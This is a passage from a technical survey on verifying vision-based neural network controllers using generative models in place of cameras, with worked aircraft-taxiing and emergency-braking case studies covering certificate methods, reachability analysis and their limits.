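for every state in a chosen region. As in Yang and Rinard's road example, the inputs determine the correct answer, so the proof covers all the images that the generator can draw for the region.

The black-and-white images came from a driving simulator and were 16 by 16 pixels. The generator had two hidden layers of 64 units and the estimator had one. Serrano and colleagues divided the region, about 2.6 metres by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), into 400 cells. A general-purpose solver proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at once. Yang and Rinard's tool had covered far more tiles in less time, but they first had to write down the geometry and brightness of the road, while Serrano and colleagues needed only images labelled with distance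 and angle.

The counterexamples are states, so an engineer can use them to decide where to collect more data. Here they occurred close to the line at negative yaw angles and almost 3 metres from it at positive ones.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a diagonal gap of varying width to half of the lane markings and did not include the gap's width in the state. A CVAE had to represent the gap with one latent variable. With a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres and a different estimator, the solver verified 89 of 242 cells (37%) and found counterexamples in 88.

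### Bounds that skip the image

Large generators produce better images, but they make proofs harder. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications*, avoided this problem with AuditAI, a framework in which the generator and the classifier share an encoder. The encoder turns a photograph into a latent code. One branch turns the code back into an image, and another classifies the code directly. To verify a change of pose, the tool lets the pose part of the code vary by up to ε and computes bounds through the classifying branch alone. Because this computation skips the image branch, the size of the generator hardly affects the difficulty of the proof. Training also uses the bounds, as in certified training for rotation.

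This allowed Bharadhwaj and colleagues to use StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces, and similar models for chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. They report a *verified error*, the share of test images without a proof of the correct answer. For pneumonia in X-rays, it was 2% at ε = 0.5, 12% at 1.0 and 43% at 2.0. For detecting glasses as a face changed pose, it was 1%, 20% and 48% at the same values. On 100 ImageNet classes, it rose from 20% at ε = 0.005 to 89% at 0.02. (The paper's introduction cites a "verified accuracy" of 88%, but in the results table 88% is the verified error, so only 12% of those images had a proof.)

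The drawback is a weaker link between the proof and any image. Suppose a certificate covers pose codes from −1 to 1 for one photograph. It covers a second photograph of the same person from another angle only if the encoder gives that photograph a pose code in this range and leaves the rest of the code unchanged, which the proof does not establish. The deployment rule makes the link even weaker. It accepts a new image if the tested part of its code lies in an interval computed from all the training images, whatever the rest of the code contains, so it may accept an image that has no certificate.

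Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the link for brightness by changing the pixels of real photographs. Of 1,000 images certified at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as vulnerable in pixel space, but the true number may be lower because their bound-propagation method can fail to verify safe images. An independent pneumonia detector gave the expected answer on 85% of generated X-rays at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2.0. Some of the disagreements are probably the detector's mistakes, but others may come from images with the wrong label.

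Large generators can also be included directly in a proof if they have few inputs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the image, and the task is to prove that the two distances nearly match. The proof would establish that the networks agree, but they were trained together and could share a mistake about what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like.

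Diffusion models, which some smoothing methods use to clean noisy images, are a harder case because they run a large network many times to produce one image. A deterministic verifier would have to carry its bounds through every run, as though the runs formed a single very deep network. Smoothing can use a diffusion model as the generator, but the resulting certificates are statistical.

### Directions that mix several changes

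A specification such as "the pose may vary" assumes that one direction in the latent space changes only the pose, but training does not guarantee this. In Serrano and colleagues' second experiment, the latent variable for the gap in the line could also shift the view of the road, which would have made the stated distance wrong. They prevented this by shrinking the encoder until it had too little capacity to carry the extra information.

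The moustache direction has a similar weakness. Mirman and colleagues computed it from about 80,000 labelled photographs, and people with moustaches differ from other people in other ways too. For example, most are men. If the direction also makes a face look older, a classifier that stops answering "young" may be right, and a proof that it always answers "young" may certify a mistake. The attributes that failed the test could therefore have failed because the classifier is faulty, because the direction changes other features too, or because the correct answer changed.

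*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes a partial remedy called GCert. It briefly retrains an existing generator so that separate latent directions control separate features and the image changes continuously along each one. The verifier then certifies the classifier along a segment in the chosen direction. The proof is deterministic for that segment, but the separation of features is learned, so an engineer has to check it by looking at images.

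The same issue arises for controllers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) groups latent codes into convex regions, each with a range of correct actions, and adds images with altered brightness and motion blur to the data. The proof assumes these changes don't affect the correct action, which is reasonable for mild blur but doubtful when the blur hides the road. The next section covers generators inside the control loop, where their errors can build up over time.

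### Distances that people cannot interpret

Unlike a rotation of 10 degrees, a latent radius of 0.5 has a scale that depends on the generator and, in a CVAE, on the photograph. A CVAE's radius is measured in units of the prior network's standard deviation σ(x), so two certificates with the same radius can cover different amounts of change. The ball is centred on the prior network's mean, which also varies with the photograph. This mean corresponds to a typical altered image, so a small ball may not contain the original photograph.

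The radii in Wu and colleagues' table are small relative to the distribution of the generator's latent variables. If all eight variables follow a standard normal distribution and all of them affect the image, a ball of radius 0.5 contains at most 0.05% of random draws. If only one variable affects the image, the ball contains 38%. Certifying 89 digits out of 100 would be a very modest result in the first case and a substantial one in the second, and the radius alone does not determine which case applies.

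A larger radius can also add new kinds of change instead of stronger versions of the same one. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 set, a radius of 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression at their highest strength but leaves out frost, fog and snow. Describing a classifier only as "robust to radius 5" would leave out which kinds of change the set includes, which is the most important fact about it.

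An engineer can give the radius a physical meaning by encoding real images with known amounts of change. If the codes for fog with a visibility above 200 metres all fall within a radius of 3, the engineer can report that visibility along with the radius so that other people can judge the range. The proof still may not cover every such image, because the decoder may reproduce some of them poorly. The engineer can also make the physical quantity an input to the generator, as Serrano and colleagues did with distance and yaw.

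People can also judge the generated images directly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed online workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. For ε up to 1.0, the workers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. At 4.0 and above, they were right more than 70% of the time, and the paper recommends leaving such ranges out of the stated guarantee. But workers without medical training cannot confirm that a generated image still shows pneumonia, and the certificate depends on that label.

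Latent distance has a direct meaning when the latent code is part of the working system. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a radio link that saves bandwidth by sending an encoder's latent code for an image instead of its pixels. A decoder at the other end rebuilds the data for a third network to use, and an attacker can add noise to the code in transit. Their tool verifies the three networks together and proved 44% of 600 robustness properties. Because the receiver runs the same decoder that was verified, the proofs depend on the assumed limit on the attacker's noise but not on how well a generator imitates the world.

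## Aircraft taxiing: proving a vision-based controller safe with a generated camera

A certificate for one image cannot show that a vehicle stays on its path, because each steering command affects where the vehicle goes and therefore the next camera image. A proof about this *closed loop* has to cover the vehicle's motion over successive steps. The standard test case is a small aircraft that uses a camera on its wing to steer itself along a runway.

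### The aircraft and its controller

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built an early version of the taxiing task in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A Cessna 208B rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. From each picture, a neural network estimates the *crosstrack position* p, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the *heading error* θ, the angle between its nose and the centreline. A proportional control law then steers the aircraft to reduce both errors. The task resembles that of TaxiNet, a Boeing network that *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) studies using a scenario language.

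The software shrinks each picture from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones. It crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resizes the rest and divides it into 128 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It replaces each block with one pixel, whose value is the average of the block's 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts the values so that every picture has the same average brightness. The network that processes these pictures has only 32 ReLUs.

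Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off centre and 20 degrees off heading. After 20 seconds, it was always within about 1 metre of the centreline and 2 degrees of the right heading. They then searched for pixel noise that would make the controller fail, choosing a new pattern for each image. Noise of at most 0.028 per pixel, or 7 steps out of 255, steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 images. This controller therefore cannot be proved safe against all noise of that size, even though such a sequence of patterns is unlikely on a real runway.

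### Safety in metres and in pixels

To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Its position and heading are only two numbers, so an engineer can cover every combination with a grid. But the controller receives 128 pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them are pictures of this runway from 3 metres left of centre. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, identifies these two obstacles to using earlier closed-loop methods on images: the inputs have many dimensions, and the set of plausible inputs is not well defined.

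In 2021, Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer avoided both problems by replacing the camera with a generator that produces an image of the runway for any given position and heading. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, illustrate the change with a car 5 metres ahead. Restricting a claim to the images that one particular generator can draw of such a car gives it a precise meaning, which a claim about all images of the car lacks.

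### One second of steering by hand

The team's model moves the aircraft in steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi, \qquad \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

Here v is 5 metres per second, L is the 5-metre distance between the front and back wheels, φ is the steering angle, and $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates. The controller updates φ once per second, so each command lasts 20 steps.

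Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off centre and points straight down the runway, and the controller has perfect estimates of both. The steering angle is −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees. In the first step, p stays at 5 because sin 0 = 0, and the heading changes by 0.05 × tan(−3.7°) = −0.0032 radians, or −0.19 degrees. After 20 steps, the heading is −3.7 degrees and the aircraft is 4.85 metres off centre. The next steering angle is gentler, at −0.74 × 4.85 + 0.44 × 3.7 = −2.0 degrees, because the aircraft already points toward the centre.

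The gain of 0.74 works only with angles in degrees. In radians, a steering angle of −3.7 would be more than half a turn, and the tangent of the steering angle would become infinite at 2.1 metres off centre. Converted to radians, the gain is 0.74 × π/180 = 0.013 per metre, which is the value in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025). The gain of 0.44 stays the same because it multiplies an angle to give another angle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the heading in radians but keeps 0.74, so anyone who rebuilds the system from that description has to convert the gain.

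In the same calculation starting from 9 metres off centre, the aircraft is still 3.3 metres off after 7 seconds and 0.2 metres off after 16. The control law therefore needs roughly 15 seconds to centre the aircraft, even with a perfect camera.

### Training a generator and making it smaller

The team collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, along with the position p and heading θ for each. They used these to train a *conditional generative adversarial network* (cGAN), which consists of two networks. The generator produces an image from p, θ and two latent variables. The discriminator takes an image with its p and θ and classifies it as real (from X-Plane) or generated. The two networks are trained against each other until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones.

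Here the latent variables have to account for differences such as the aircraft's distance along the runway. Akinwande and colleagues point out that this distance affects the picture but is not part of the state.

The first generator was a convolutional network with 2.76 million parameters, which was too complicated to verify easily. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network with 232,000 parameters to imitate it, a process called *distillation*. The smaller network seems to have lost little accuracy, since its root-mean-square pixel error on held-out images was 0.0407, compared with 0.0414 for the original.

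The team then connected the small generator to the controller. The combined network takes four inputs (position, heading and the two latent variables) and outputs the estimates that determine the steering angle.

### Following cells until nothing changes

The team then checked the loop in four steps:

1. Divide the positions from −11 to 11 metres and the headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 parts each. This gives 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees.
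2. For each cell, use a network verifier to bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent value between −0.8 and 0.8.
3. Combine these limits with the equations of motion to get a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. The next heading rises with both the current heading and the steering angle, so the two highest values together give the upper limit and the two lowest give the lower limit.
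4. List every cell that the box touches as a successor of the original cell.

A search through the list then finds the safe starting cells. It begins with the set of cells more than 10 metres from the centreline and adds every cell that has a successor already in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add, which must happen because the number of cells is finite. No chain of successors leads off the runway from the remaining cells, so an aircraft that starts in one of them stays on the runway for an unlimited time, as long as the model applies.

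A second search finds where the aircraft ends up. It starts with all the cells within 10 metres and 10 degrees, and repeatedly replaces them with their successors until the set stops changing. In both searches, the latent variables can take new values every second, so the proof covers any sequence of images the generator can produce.

### What the team proved

The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states, and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds if it starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. Later versions of the calculation gave longer settling times, with 20 seconds in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) and 22 seconds in the work of Cai and colleagues.

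An aircraft can leave the runway before settling near the centre. If it starts 10 metres out and points outward by 10 degrees, it crosses the edge immediately and then returns. The second search can follow it because the grid extends to 11 metres. Akinwande and colleagues restate the benchmark so that an aircraft starting anywhere in this region must never go beyond 10 metres. No controller can meet this requirement, because an aircraft that starts at the edge pointing outward crosses it before any steering takes effect.

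When a chain of successors leads off the runway, the starting cell is *inconclusive*. The danger is sometimes real. For example, an aircraft 9.9 metres out and pointing 20 degrees outward will leave the runway within a tenth of a second, whatever the controller does. In other cells, the controller may steer badly on some of the generated images. But the chain may also exist only because the boxes are too large, in which case no trajectory follows it.

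### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues traced the oversized boxes to two sources. The first, *one-step error*, arises because the method bounds the steering angle separately from the state that produced it. For example, one cell covers positions from 4.98 to 5.16 metres and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees. If the estimates are perfect, the controller turns an aircraft in this cell by between −4.03 and −3.69 degrees in one second. Adding the limits gives a new heading between 0 − 4.03 = −4.03 and 0.47 − 3.69 = −3.22 degrees.

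But the strongest turn occurs only when the heading is 0.47 degrees, not 0. Calculating the new heading directly from each starting state gives a range of −3.82 to −3.43 degrees, which is about half as wide. The looser box touches six cells on the team's grid, and the tighter one touches four.

The remedy is to attach the equations of motion to the network and bound the next state directly, an approach called *composition*. Cai and colleagues first added the equations as an extra layer for α,β-CROWN. This failed because the tool's initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then used nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact set of outputs as a collection of *star sets*, which preserve each output's dependence on the inputs. They approximated the sine and tangent with straight lines and added an allowance for the largest error.

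*Multi-step error* comes from rounding to whole cells after every second. In the example above, the possible states span 0.20 metres and 0.39 degrees, but the four cells they touch span 0.34 metres and 0.94 degrees. The next step starts from every state in those cells, including some the aircraft cannot reach, and the excess grows with each step.

*Unrolling* reduces this error by joining two seconds of the loop into one network, in which the generator, the controller and the motion each appear twice. The method carries forward only the states after two seconds, so rounding adds error half as often. It must still check the states after one second, because the aircraft could leave the runway and return before the next check. The table shows the results for the taxiing system, including the latent variables. The second and third columns count the cells that the aircraft might reach from one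 starting cell.

| Method | Cells after 1 s | Cells after 2 s | Final set | Settling time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 55 | 661 cells | 22 s | – |
| Composition | 13 | 40 | 383 cells | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Composition and two-second unrolling | – | 25 | 240 cells | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final set has 661 cells, making it 175% larger than the 240-cell set with unrolling. The larger set covers about the same area as a rectangle 4.5 metres by 12 degrees, and the smaller set about 2.6 metres by 7.5 degrees. Both describe the same aircraft and generator, so the difference comes entirely from the analysis.

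Sometimes the difference decides whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 metres of the centreline, only the unrolled version proved that it stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed but composition alone was enough. Unrolling took 77 times as much computing as composition. Each extra second unrolled adds another copy of every layer and two more latent variables, and the researchers stopped at two seconds.

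### Why slow steering is easier to verify

This kind of proof gets harder when the controller steers more often than once per second, even though steering more often should normally improve control. At 20 commands per second, an aircraft with a heading error of 1 degree moves sideways by about 4 millimetres between commands, but rounding to whole cells can move the edge of the reachable set by 17 centimetres in the same time.

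ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that the share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway fell as the controller issued commands more often, from 90% at one command per second to 89% at two, 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. For a controller that steers continuously, they raised the share to 83% by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error allowance, and following the motion with a standard tool for differential equations.

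These percentages are not fully proved, because α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute the error allowances for about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. The tools also found a few counterexamples, about 5% outside the allowance, so the researchers widened the allowances by 10% for the final figure. The comparison still shows that the original result depends on the slow steering, because changing only the control frequency can eliminate the entire verified region.

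### Using measured errors instead of generated images

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu and colleagues, avoids the generator by replacing the perception network with a table of measured error probabilities. The researchers divided position into five bands and heading into three, then ran a taxiing network on 11,108 images. It chose the right position band for 62% of the images and the right heading band for 70%. Accuracy was 84% in one band but only 25% in another. The table gives the probability of each estimate for each true band, so the researchers can use a model of the control loop to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

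This method works for a network of any size because the analysis doesn't use the network's internals. It also produces a probability, which can be more useful than "inconclusive". But the result holds only if errors occur at the measured rates, and a simple table of those rates treats errors at successive steps as independent. Suppose the network makes a certain error in 10% of pictures, and five in a row would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The probability of five in a row is 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but about 1 in 10 if they are caused by a shadow that is present throughout one run in ten.

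A third option is to assume a limit on the estimation error and analyse the controller under the worst error within that limit at every moment. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* uses this approach to compare control laws. If the gain on position is too high, an error in the estimated position makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. If the gain on heading is too high, the aircraft can drift off course while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline. The resulting guarantee about the control law holds only if the error from the camera and network never exceeds the assumed limit.

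### What the generator has seen

The generator was trained on images from 200 metres of one runway, which the aircraft covers in 40 seconds. The proof has no time limit, so beyond that stretch it relies on the rest of the runway looking like the training images. Skid marks, a taxiway junction or a different painted line further along could produce images outside the verified set.

The weather and lighting were also fixed. The latent variables can only represent differences that occur in the training images, so widening their range would not add rain or dusk. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much lighting can affect a taxiing network. For one true state, its published table lists 964 correct estimates out of 1,056 in bright conditions, compared with 499 out of 1,147 in the dark.

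The controller uses images of only 8 by 16 pixels, so the proof applies to the network's real input format. But most aircraft systems would need more detail, and the reduction discards information that matters for other tasks. Each block's value depends only on its 16 brightest pixels, so a dark object can cover most of the block without changing that value. The proof covers following a line and would not help with avoiding a person or a vehicle.

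Small errors in the generator could matter too. The error of 0.04 that Akinwande and colleagues measured is larger than the noise of 0.028 that steered the earlier controller off the taxiway, if both figures use the same pixel scale. This suggests a risk but doesn't prove one, because that noise was optimized to do the most harm and a generator's errors are not.

The team narrowed the range of both latent variables from −1 to 1 down to −0.8 to 0.8, because near the ends of the original range the generator drew artefacts that do not occur in pictures of the runway. These could have caused the proof to fail on impossible images. If both variables were uniformly distributed over the original range, the cut removes 36% of the combinations.

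Reducing the range can only make the proof easier, but the part that the team removed may contain the closest matches to some real images. As with any parameter range, an engineer should choose the reduced range before running the verifier, then check that real images still have close matches within it. The team's recall measure, explained in a later section, counts these matches.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, trained a taxiing generator with ten latent variables on 20,000 X-Plane images, again at 8 by 16 pixels. Across their experiments, the average error between an image and the closest generated one fell as they added latent variables. They also prove that a safety result carries over to the real camera if two conditions hold. The first is that every real image lies within a fixed distance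 of one generated for the same state, which is similar to Wong and Kolter's necessary-subset condition. The second is that the verifier covers all images within that distance of the generated ones. Their tests support the first condition on average, but the theorem needs it to hold for every image.

To limit computation, Ma and colleagues verify 2,000 randomly chosen starting states instead of covering the whole region with cells. Even if all 2,000 pass, this guarantees only with 95% confidence that at least 97% of starting states are safe. For each starting state that passes, the proof still covers every latent value, but only for a fixed number of steps.

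## Emergency braking: larger images and generators with physical parameters

The taxiing controller works from 128 grey pixels. A harder test case is emergency braking, in which a car in the CARLA simulator must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. Its frames are 32 by 32 pixels, which hold 1,024 values in grey and 3,072 in colour. Work on this problem has also produced generators whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as the height of the sun.

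### The braking problem

The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v. Twenty times per second, a perception network estimates the distance from a camera frame, and a second network turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. With a time step δ of 0.05 seconds, the car moves according to

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\delta, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - (2.53 + 5.40\,u_k)\,\delta.$$

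The car therefore decelerates at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. Cai and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres and 0.3 m/s. A cell is safe if the car stops before reaching the obstacle from every state in the cell.

No controller could make every cell safe. The car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, even at full braking. Full braking comes too late in about 32% of the grid.

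Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe and found crashes in 3,463 by simulation, which left 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. The main cause, as with frequent steering in the taxiing problem, was rounding to whole cells, because a coasting car loses only 0.13 metres per second in one step, less than the height of a cell. Without unrolling, the analysis could not prove safety even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. The 2,669 proofs needed three unrolled steps. When the controller acted ten times per second instead of twenty, the undecided share fell to 7.4%, although slightly more cells were unsafe.

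The proofs also covered very little variation in the images. The generator, a conditional GAN, has four latent variables, which followed a standard normal distribution in training. The proofs covered only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each variable, and about four in a billion training draws have all four variables in that range.

### A renderer with the sun's altitude as an input

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues proposed a different kind of generator, which they call a *stochastic world model*. A world model is a network that learns to generate what an agent would observe in an environment. Theirs generates one frame at a time from the state and a few latent variables. For the colour version of the braking problem, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

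The renderer works in four steps:

1. A linear layer turns the distance and speed into 32 small maps of 4 by 4 values.
2. Three stages of transposed convolution, each of which doubles the resolution, turn these into eight maps of 32 by 32 values.
3. The sun's altitude z rescales and shifts each map h as a whole, giving (1 + γ(z))h + β(z), where γ and β are linear in z.
4. A convolution combines the maps into an image, the altitude rescales and shifts each colour channel in the same way, and a smooth function (tanh) limits the pixel values.

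Because z acts on whole maps, it can change the scene's appearance but barely affects where the vehicle ahead appears. Training also starts with γ and β at zero, so the network at first generates images from the state alone.

This design limits the lighting effects that the renderer can draw. In a fixed state, each pixel is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude before the final tanh. A quadratic suits gradual brightening but can only approximate the jump in shade when the edge of a shadow crosses a pixel. The blends for low sun had a similar weakness.

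Akinwande and colleagues chose each part so that existing verifiers can bound it. Convolution is linear, and so is batch normalization once training has finished. They avoided layer normalization, which divides by a spread computed from its own input, because verifiers bound that division loosely. The remaining difficulty is the product in step 3, where both factors vary. For a scale s in [s_L, s_U] and a map value h in [h_L, h_U], the McCormick relaxation bounds the product between planes:

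$$\max\begin{Bmatrix} s_L h + h_L s - s_L h_L \\ s_U h + h_U s - s_U h_U \end{Bmatrix} \;\le\; s\,h \;\le\; \min\begin{Bmatrix} s_U h + h_L s - s_U h_L \\ s_L h + h_U s - s_L h_U \end{Bmatrix}.$$

Suppose s lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and h between 2 and 4. At s = 1 and h = 3, the planes give limits of 2.5 and 3.5 around the true product of 3. The gap on either side is at most a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5. Smaller cells narrow the range of h, so the bounds tighten even if the verifier never splits the range of the sun parameter.

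The data came from 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, each with a fixed sun altitude. The researchers trained on 150 drives and kept the rest for validation and testing. The final colour renderer has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

### How closely the images match

The table compares generators on held-out frames. Pixel error is the root-mean-square difference on a scale of 0 to 1. SSIM (structural similarity) measures how well local patterns of light and dark agree and equals 1 for identical images.

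| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
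| Braking, colour | GAN with attention layers | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour comparison gives the world model an advantage. It received the true sun altitude of each test frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their range, so some of the gap comes from extra information. In the grey comparison, neither generator was given the lighting, and the difference in pixel error is much smaller. The braking test frames also came from the same set of drives as the colour world model's training data, whereas the GANs' training images are unpublished and may have looked different. On the taxiing task, the distilled GAN had the advantage because its training had included the test frames, but it still scored lower.

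The best braking renderer has a pixel error of 30 steps out of 255. Whether an error this large matters depends on the controller, as a later section discusses.

### From falsification to backward analysis

To verify a cell, Akinwande and colleagues apply several analyses in turn:

1. They simulate 5,000 runs from random states in the cell with random latent values, then search in a more targeted way. If a run hits the obstacle and a recalculation at higher precision confirms it, they mark the whole cell unsafe.
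2. For the other cells, they compute limits on distance and speed one step at a time, covering every image that the generator can draw. A cell passes if its highest possible speed falls to zero while its lowest possible distance is still positive. Adjusting the slopes of the ReLU bounds tightens these limits.
3. If a cell does not pass, they cut it into 4, 16 or 36 smaller cells and try again.
4. For whatever remains, they unroll several steps into one large network.
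5. Finally, they work backward from a collision to find the states from which the car could still crash in the time left. The cell passes if the limits from step 2 exclude all of those states at some intermediate moment.

The backward step can save work. For example, suppose the forward limits at some moment guarantee a distance of at least 5 metres and a speed of at most 4 metres per second. From that speed the car stops within 3.3 metres even with the brakes off, so it cannot collide, whatever the camera shows. A purely forward proof might have to bound the images and braking commands for another 32 steps, and its limits could loosen at each step until they include a crash.

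The table shows which analysis settled each cell. The grey results use Cai and colleagues' GAN, and the colour results use the world model.

| Outcome | Grey, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward limits | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by unrolling | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
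| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure resolved every grey cell and proved 6,536 safe. Backward analysis produced most of these proofs and verified all 2,669 cells that the earlier method had proved. Those cells took less than 10 GPU-hours, while the ones that the earlier method had left undecided took about 1,030. Falsification found 35% of the grid unsafe, mostly because of the limits of the brakes, since no amount of braking can prevent a crash in about 32% of the grid.

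This complete result applies to the grey GAN, which has the lowest SSIM in the fidelity table and the very narrow latent box. The colour result covers a more meaningful set of images but is unfinished. It settles 82% of the cells, and Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The last fifth of the grey cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours. If the colour version follows the same pattern, the full analysis will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

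The bounds rely on 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors in the bounding software. Szász and colleagues exploited such errors.

### The cost of attention layers

The colour result also uses a different perception network from the one in the released benchmark, which has *attention layers*. These layers weigh each part of an image according to its content, so they multiply quantities that all depend on the image. Verifiers lack efficient bounds for such layers. To measure the effect, Akinwande and colleagues spent about 10 GPU-hours verifying each of three perception networks, starting with the same block of 100 cells and moving on to others if they finished it.

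| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At equal accuracy, switching to attention raised the time per proof from about 5 minutes to 11. Verifying the largest network took nearly an hour per cell, but its distance error was less than half as large. An engineer who picks the easiest network to verify would therefore give up accuracy that matters for braking.

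The colour GAN was harder still. Its verification problem did not fit in the roughly 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100. Cai and colleagues had left only 7.8% of cells undecided with that generator at ten commands per second, in about 3,600 hours, but reported no result for it at twenty.

### Other replacements for the camera

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables and used a *deterministic world model* that generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning force the verifier to consider images that the camera never produces. On a braking task with 96-by-96-pixel frames, their bounds on the safety margin were about a quarter as wide as with a GAN. But when the brake strength and base deceleration could vary as well as distance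 and speed, 56% of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds.

A model that generates only one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting. Suppose a patch of road has a brightness of 0.8 at noon and 0.2 at dusk, and both are equally common in the training data. The single value with the smallest squared error is 0.5, so the proof would cover a road that looks like neither noon nor dusk. Geng and colleagues list large lighting variations among the cases their model may not handle.

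Their training penalises the generator when the controller responds differently to a generated image and the real one, a difference that pixel scores don't measure. On a simple task in which a car must climb out of a valley, this reduced the average gap between real and generated trajectories from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%, although the pixel error rose slightly. The drawback is that the generator now depends on the controller under test, so a new controller may need a new generator. Akinwande and colleagues fit their generator to the images alone.

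Variational autoencoders can generate varied images, but their latent variables have no physical scale. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* uses one with eight latent variables for road images of 80 by 64 pixels. Brightness is not an input to the decoder, so lighting enters only through the altered training images mentioned earlier. The larger of the two controllers met all five requirements when the training images ranged from 60% to 140% of their original brightness, and three when they ranged from 50% to 150%. These ranges do not describe the set of images covered by the proofs. The proofs also cover only single steering decisions, leaving the closed loop for later work.

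Some of the taxiing studies replaced the camera and perception network with measured error rates or an assumed error limit. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, instead derive a set of permitted estimates from a safety requirement. For each cell of the state space, they fit a line that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true value. They then calculate how far an estimate can be from that line before the controller might violate a safety condition, and make the permitted set slightly smaller than that limit. The system is safe by construction if every estimate falls inside its set, but testing is needed to find out whether real estimates do.

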